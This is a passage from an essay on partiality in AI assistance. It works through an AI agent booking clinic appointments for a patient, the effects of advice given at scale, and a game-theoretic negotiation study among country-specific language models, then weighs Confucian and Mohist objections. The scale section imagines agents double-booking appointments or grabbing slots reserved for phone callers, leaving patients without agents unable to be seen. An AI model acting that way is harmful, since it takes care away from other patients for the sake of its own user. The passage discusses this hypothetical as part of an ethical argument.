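For Paul's appointment, the answer depends on whom the agent works for. If it works for Paul, it can search quickly and accept an appointment the clinic offers him, but it must not exaggerate his illness. If it knows that someone else's need is much more urgent, it should tell Paul and let him decide whether to wait. If the agent works for the clinic, it should treat Paul like any other patient and follow the clinic's rules on urgency. The same model may do both jobs in different conversations, as two lawyers with the same training can represent opposite sides.

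### When millions of people ask

One person's choice to put family first barely affects anybody else. A model that gives the same advice to millions of people is closer to a government setting a policy, and a policy can be self-defeating in the way Ana and Ben's partiality was.

Suppose a clinic has 100 appointments for 100 patients, each of whom has an AI agent. If one agent books two appointments in case its user's plans change, one patient misses out. If all the agents try this, the fastest 50 take all 100 appointments and the other 50 patients have none until somebody cancels. Each agent has done its best for its own user. But before booking opens, a patient with an average agent has only an even chance of being seen, even though there are enough appointments for everybody.

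Ana and Ben had to act without communicating, but a developer can stop all its agents from double-booking with a single decision. Its users would have reason to want this even if they cared only about themselves. This gives developers a strong argument for fair rules about an AI's own acts, but not for equal concern, since the rule against double-booking doesn't require Paul's agent to give up his only place to someone sicker.

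Agreements among users also leave some people out. Patients without an AI agent gain little from agents treating one another well if those agents still take every appointment within seconds. They are in the same position as the orphan who lived next door to Ana and Ben. The clinic could protect them by reserving some appointments for people who telephone, and AI agents should not telephone to take those appointments.

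The comparison with a policy is weaker for advice, because people can ignore advice or ask another model, but advice still matters at this scale. If a million users each had $5,000 to spare and followed advice to give it to strangers, they would give $5 billion, perhaps to a few charities that couldn't spend it well. Advice to keep the money in the family could cost strangers the same amount. Leaving the choice to users is also a policy, because their choice will depend partly on whether the model mentions strangers. A developer will therefore influence how partial people are whatever it does, but it can avoid pushing everyone in the same direction.

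### Is the layered standard just liberalism?

Leaving people free in private while binding them to common rules in public is a familiar liberal idea. A critic could say that the layered standard is this same idea, imposed on everyone and presented as common ground.

One way to look for real common ground is to let the different sides negotiate. This is one approach within "pluralistic alignment", the attempt to build AI that serves people with conflicting values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, trained a model for each of eight countries, including China, Iraq and the United States, on answers from the World Values Survey. Pairs of these models then negotiated over 457 disputed topics. They scored each proposal by a weighted sum:

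*U* = 5 × consistency + 5 × acceptance + 2 × novelty

Consistency is how similar the proposal is to that side's original position. Acceptance is how similar it is to the other side's current position. Novelty, which discourages the models from repeating themselves, is how much the proposal differs from that side's earlier ones. The negotiation ends when neither side can improve its score with a new proposal, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The researchers took the idea of keeping core principles while compromising on others from John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people with different moral outlooks support the same principles, each for their own reasons.

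This method averaged 84 per cent on the researchers' main measure of acceptance, compared with about 40 per cent for two simpler methods. In ordinary debates between the American and Thai models, outcomes tended to drift towards the values of English-speaking countries. The structured method may therefore prevent one side's values from replacing the other's.

But the 84 per cent reflects how well the models could predict each other's text. Nobody asked people in Thailand or Iraq whether they accepted the results. A compromise between two sides can also be unfair to somebody who isn't represented. If one side would write Karin's statement and the other would refuse, they might settle on a vague statement that the friend was "not going very fast". The pedestrian would have no reason to accept that. In disputes about partiality, looking for rules that each tradition could support with its own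 ideas is more useful than looking for a point halfway between them.

A Confucian could support many of the firm rules. Mencius said Shun could not stop his father's arrest, Confucius did not mention lying to a magistrate, and the saying about the gate puts duty first outside the family. But the Confucian would have to accept that a model following the layered standard would not help Shun carry his father, a killer, out of reach of the law, or help him make his unqualified brother a lord.

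He would object more strongly to the freedom in private life. He considers looking after one's father a duty, and telling a neglectful son "it's up to you" treats that duty as a personal preference.

A Mohist would be happier with the rules, but would object to how they treat surplus wealth. Under the layered standard, a model would help a rich couple plan their son's third holiday of the year while an orphan nearby went hungry.

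So the Confucian and the Mohist both object to a model that is indifferent to how people use their freedom, but the layered standard doesn't require indifference. If the neglectful son asks how to spend a free weekend, the model can mention that his father has been alone since the funeral. If the couple ask how to use an unexpected bonus, it can list helping the orphan as one option. But it shouldn't refuse to plan the holiday, or repeat the point every time they ask about hotels.

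The critic is still partly right, because the permission to ignore good advice is a liberal element and neither school thought that care for others was optional. But a developer can defend the permission without saying that care is optional. A grandmother who scolds her grandson for neglecting his father knows them both and has to face them at New Year. A company whose model talks to hundreds of millions of strangers knows very little about most of their families and does not suffer if its advice divides them. Confucians also have their own reason to be wary of distant authorities that interfere between parents and children, as Guo's memories of the Cultural Revolution show. Mohists have less reason to accept the permission, because they expected rulers to reward impartial care and punish its opposite, and they would have to be persuaded that an AI company is not a wise ruler.
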